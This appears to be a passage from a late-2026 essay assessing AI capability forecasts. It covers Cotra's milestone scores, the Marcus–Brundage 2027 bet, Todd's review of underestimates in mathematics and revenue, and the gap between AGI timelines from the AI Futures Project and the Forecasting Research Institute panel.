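| Games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Nearly done | Make a ten-minute film fit for a festival | Not done |
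| Game design | Make a simple story game | Probably done | Make an excellent story game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper for a top journal | Arguably done |

Cotra judged that AI was reaching milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. Progress was well ahead of her forecast in mathematics but only about on schedule in logistics. AI seemed to have every skill needed to organise a birthday party, yet she knew of no public example of an AI doing so from start to finish. Claude Fable rated an unreported case as likely, while OpenAI's Sol rated it as unlikely. Cotra suspected that an agent could do it if somebody spent more on the setup than a child's party would justify.

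Wedding planning is better evidence of a real limit. Planners charge a lot, so people have an obvious reason to automate the work, and Cotra was sure she would have heard about the first success. She expected poor reliability and judgement to cause the most trouble. She also pointed out that she had picked tasks that were easy to specify, which favours AI, so the gap between mathematics and ordinary organising may be wider than her scores suggest.

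The mathematics paper was only "arguably done" because several people doubted that an agent could explain its results well enough for a journal. The mathematician Daniel Litt, a leading sceptic, was more generous. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, he conceded a bet on a similar question. The bet had grown out of a 2025 thread in which he mocked inflated predictions about AI.

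### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

The best-known bet on general capability ends in December 2027. Gary Marcus doubts that current methods will lead to general intelligence, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, expects fast progress. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, set out ten tasks in December 2024. They described four as within reach of ordinary adults, two as expert work and four as the limit of what the most proficient people can do:

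- Ordinary adults: follow a new film, knowing when to laugh; answer searching questions about a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries good enough for *The New York Times*; and learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours.
- Experts: write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
- The most proficient people: write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, screenplays worthy of an Oscar, and published proofs in a form a computer can check, and make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.

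Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight. If he loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses, and if he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. In an ordinary wager, Brundage should accept those odds only if he were more than 91% confident of winning. But both men have promised to donate their amounts whatever happens, so the result decides only who picks the charity. In an early snapshot of the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance.

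The terms sensibly address several problems in judging failures. AI doesn't need to have done a task already if it could do it with about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, so a lack of commercial interest doesn't count against it. Some adaptation to each task is allowed, but ten separate systems would not count. Marcus and Brundage also left out physical work, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, which was on an earlier list in Marcus and Wadhwa (2022).

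The bet is still open, and a panel of judges will decide it. The proof-checking task seems closest to completion. The suggested test uses 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and allows no failures, and models have already produced enormous proofs in Lean. The judges may have to decide whether a famous theorem counts as a "scientific discovery", and whether AI found it with little enough human help. Success at video games is less certain than the ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest. In one project Cotra examined, agents won six of ten runs of Slay the Spire at the lowest difficulty but none of 21 at a higher one, despite a harness made for the game.

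Brundage loses if AI fails more than two of the ten tasks, so if it can write neither a prize-worthy book nor a prize-worthy screenplay, it has to succeed at all eight others. Cotra still considered AI agents' writing poor in August, so Marcus could win even if AI manages all four tasks meant for ordinary adults. Such a win would only weakly support the argument from failures at ordinary work, because few people could write such a book or screenplay either.

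### Did almost everyone expect too little?

Benjamin Todd's October 2026 review scored forecasts, including Todd's own, against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters (people with excellent records in predicting world events) and the public had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well.

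The largest errors were in mathematics. Todd expected the best model to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026, but a model scored 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but they had passed that rate by July. Programming forecasts were also too low. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected a score of 14% on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% only by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

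Some forecasts of AI progress were accurate or too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined forecasts for the end of 2025 and found that the median was almost right on FrontierMath, at 40% against an actual 40.7%, but 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. According to Planned Obsolescence, Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue.

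Todd's conclusion applies only weakly to ordinary work. Forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%, so they underestimated it, but by much less than in mathematics. That figure also measures help, not work that AI finished alone. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Todd also forecast $225 billion in annual revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026, but thought this might prove too high. Revenue shows that customers find AI useful, but they may be buying a better tool for their staff, not a replacement. Ho gave low odds of handing three regular tasks to AI during 2026, which is closer to a forecast of ordinary work, and those odds have not looked too pessimistic.

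### What AI researchers expected

Large surveys of AI researchers also show how much the wording of a question matters. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences. The two dates that Aguilera Briones cites, 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation, come from this survey.

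Those dates are hard to reconcile, because an occupation consists of tasks. Both questions were about when the technology would be good enough, not when employers would adopt it, so slow adoption shouldn't explain the gap. The gap probably arose because researchers answered the question about occupations after considering particular jobs, such as surgeon and retail salesperson. Thinking about real jobs may have reminded them of difficulties they overlooked when thinking about tasks in general, or it may just have made full automation harder to imagine. The answers were also unstable. Since a survey a year before, the date for tasks had become 13 years earlier and the date for occupations 48 years earlier.

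The surveys' predictions for particular tasks are easier to check. The first three and last three dates in the table are median forecasts of when AI would have an even chance of success. Todd reports the median for mathematics, which comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers.

| Task | Survey | Expected date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate languages | 2016 | 2024 | About on time for everyday text |
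| Write a high-school essay | 2016 | 2026 | Early; language models could do it by 2023 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2023 | 2025 | Probably possible before the survey |
| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | 2024 | About 2054 | 2026, some 28 years early |
| Drive a truck | 2016 | 2027 | Not due; people still drive nearly all trucks |
| Work in retail | 2016 | 2031 | Not due |
| Work as a surgeon | 2016 | 2053 | Not due |

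Researchers underestimated AI most at the task people find hardest, less than two years before AI managed it. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to foresee the mathematical progress. According to Todd, Marcus dismissed Schmidt's forecast as "pure fantasy". The three jobs at the bottom of the table all involve physical work, and their forecast dates haven't passed, so the surveys can't yet show whether researchers are equally bad at forecasting ordinary occupations.

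### 2027 or 2050

Two groups of forecasters now give dates more than twenty years apart. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026 predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development a great deal. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest gave it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The update also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Croxton's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel similarly moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

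The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert on a panel surveyed in April and May expected AGI in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming that it comes this century. Lee (2026) explains in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the panel's definition of AGI requires AI to outperform top professionals across non-physical work at no more than five times the human cost.

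Ordinary work is therefore central to the panel's question, and a system that excelled at research but could not run a payroll would not qualify. The AI Futures Project gives ordinary work very little direct weight. It relies mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, and it reasons that once AI can do AI research, it will soon fix its own remaining weaknesses. On that view, failing to organise a wedding matters only if the same weakness would stop a system from doing research.

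It might, because the weaknesses Epoch found in models' research work in November would be serious faults in someone meant to replace the best researchers. But the panel answered before the mathematical results of the summer and autumn, and its members have tended to underestimate AI. Both groups could be right about their own milestones only if other office work were automated decades after AI research.

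Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* falls between the two. It defines AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2034. It treats confusion and invented facts as steadily shrinking faults in systems already clever enough for most jobs. That is more useful than treating failures as permanent, provided somebody measures whether they are shrinking.

### Which forecasters have earned more trust?

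Sceptics have been reliable about what AI can do at a given moment when they named a system and a task. For example, they were right that the agents of 2025 could not complete most freelance projects. They were less reliable when they inferred from such failures that language models lacked some basic ability, since the same kind of model later solved new puzzles and proved new theorems.

Forecasters who extended measured trends have predicted dates more accurately than those who reasoned from failures, at least one or two years ahead. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) gives an example over a longer period. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, forecast that text predictors would become chatbots and then agents, and that 2026 would be the age of the AI assistant. Most of his technical predictions held up, but most of his political and cultural ones did not.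 This record is a reason to trust such forecasters about next year's benchmarks, but a much weaker reason to trust their dates for AGI, because none of those has been tested.

Sceptics have been more accurate about automation so far. Radiologists kept their jobs, and AI agents did not join the workforce in 2025 as Altman expected. Trend-based forecasters also did well when they predicted little effect on employment, so the people who were wrong were mainly those who assumed that an impressive ability would quickly replace workers.

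A much better test comes at the end of 2027, the deadline for the bet, the AI Futures Project's forecast of automated researchers and the predictions in *My AI Predictions for 2027*. In October, the investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* listed "AGI 2027" as the last of its nine predictions. This prominent forecast will be harder to score because, as Lee points out, the report did not define AGI.
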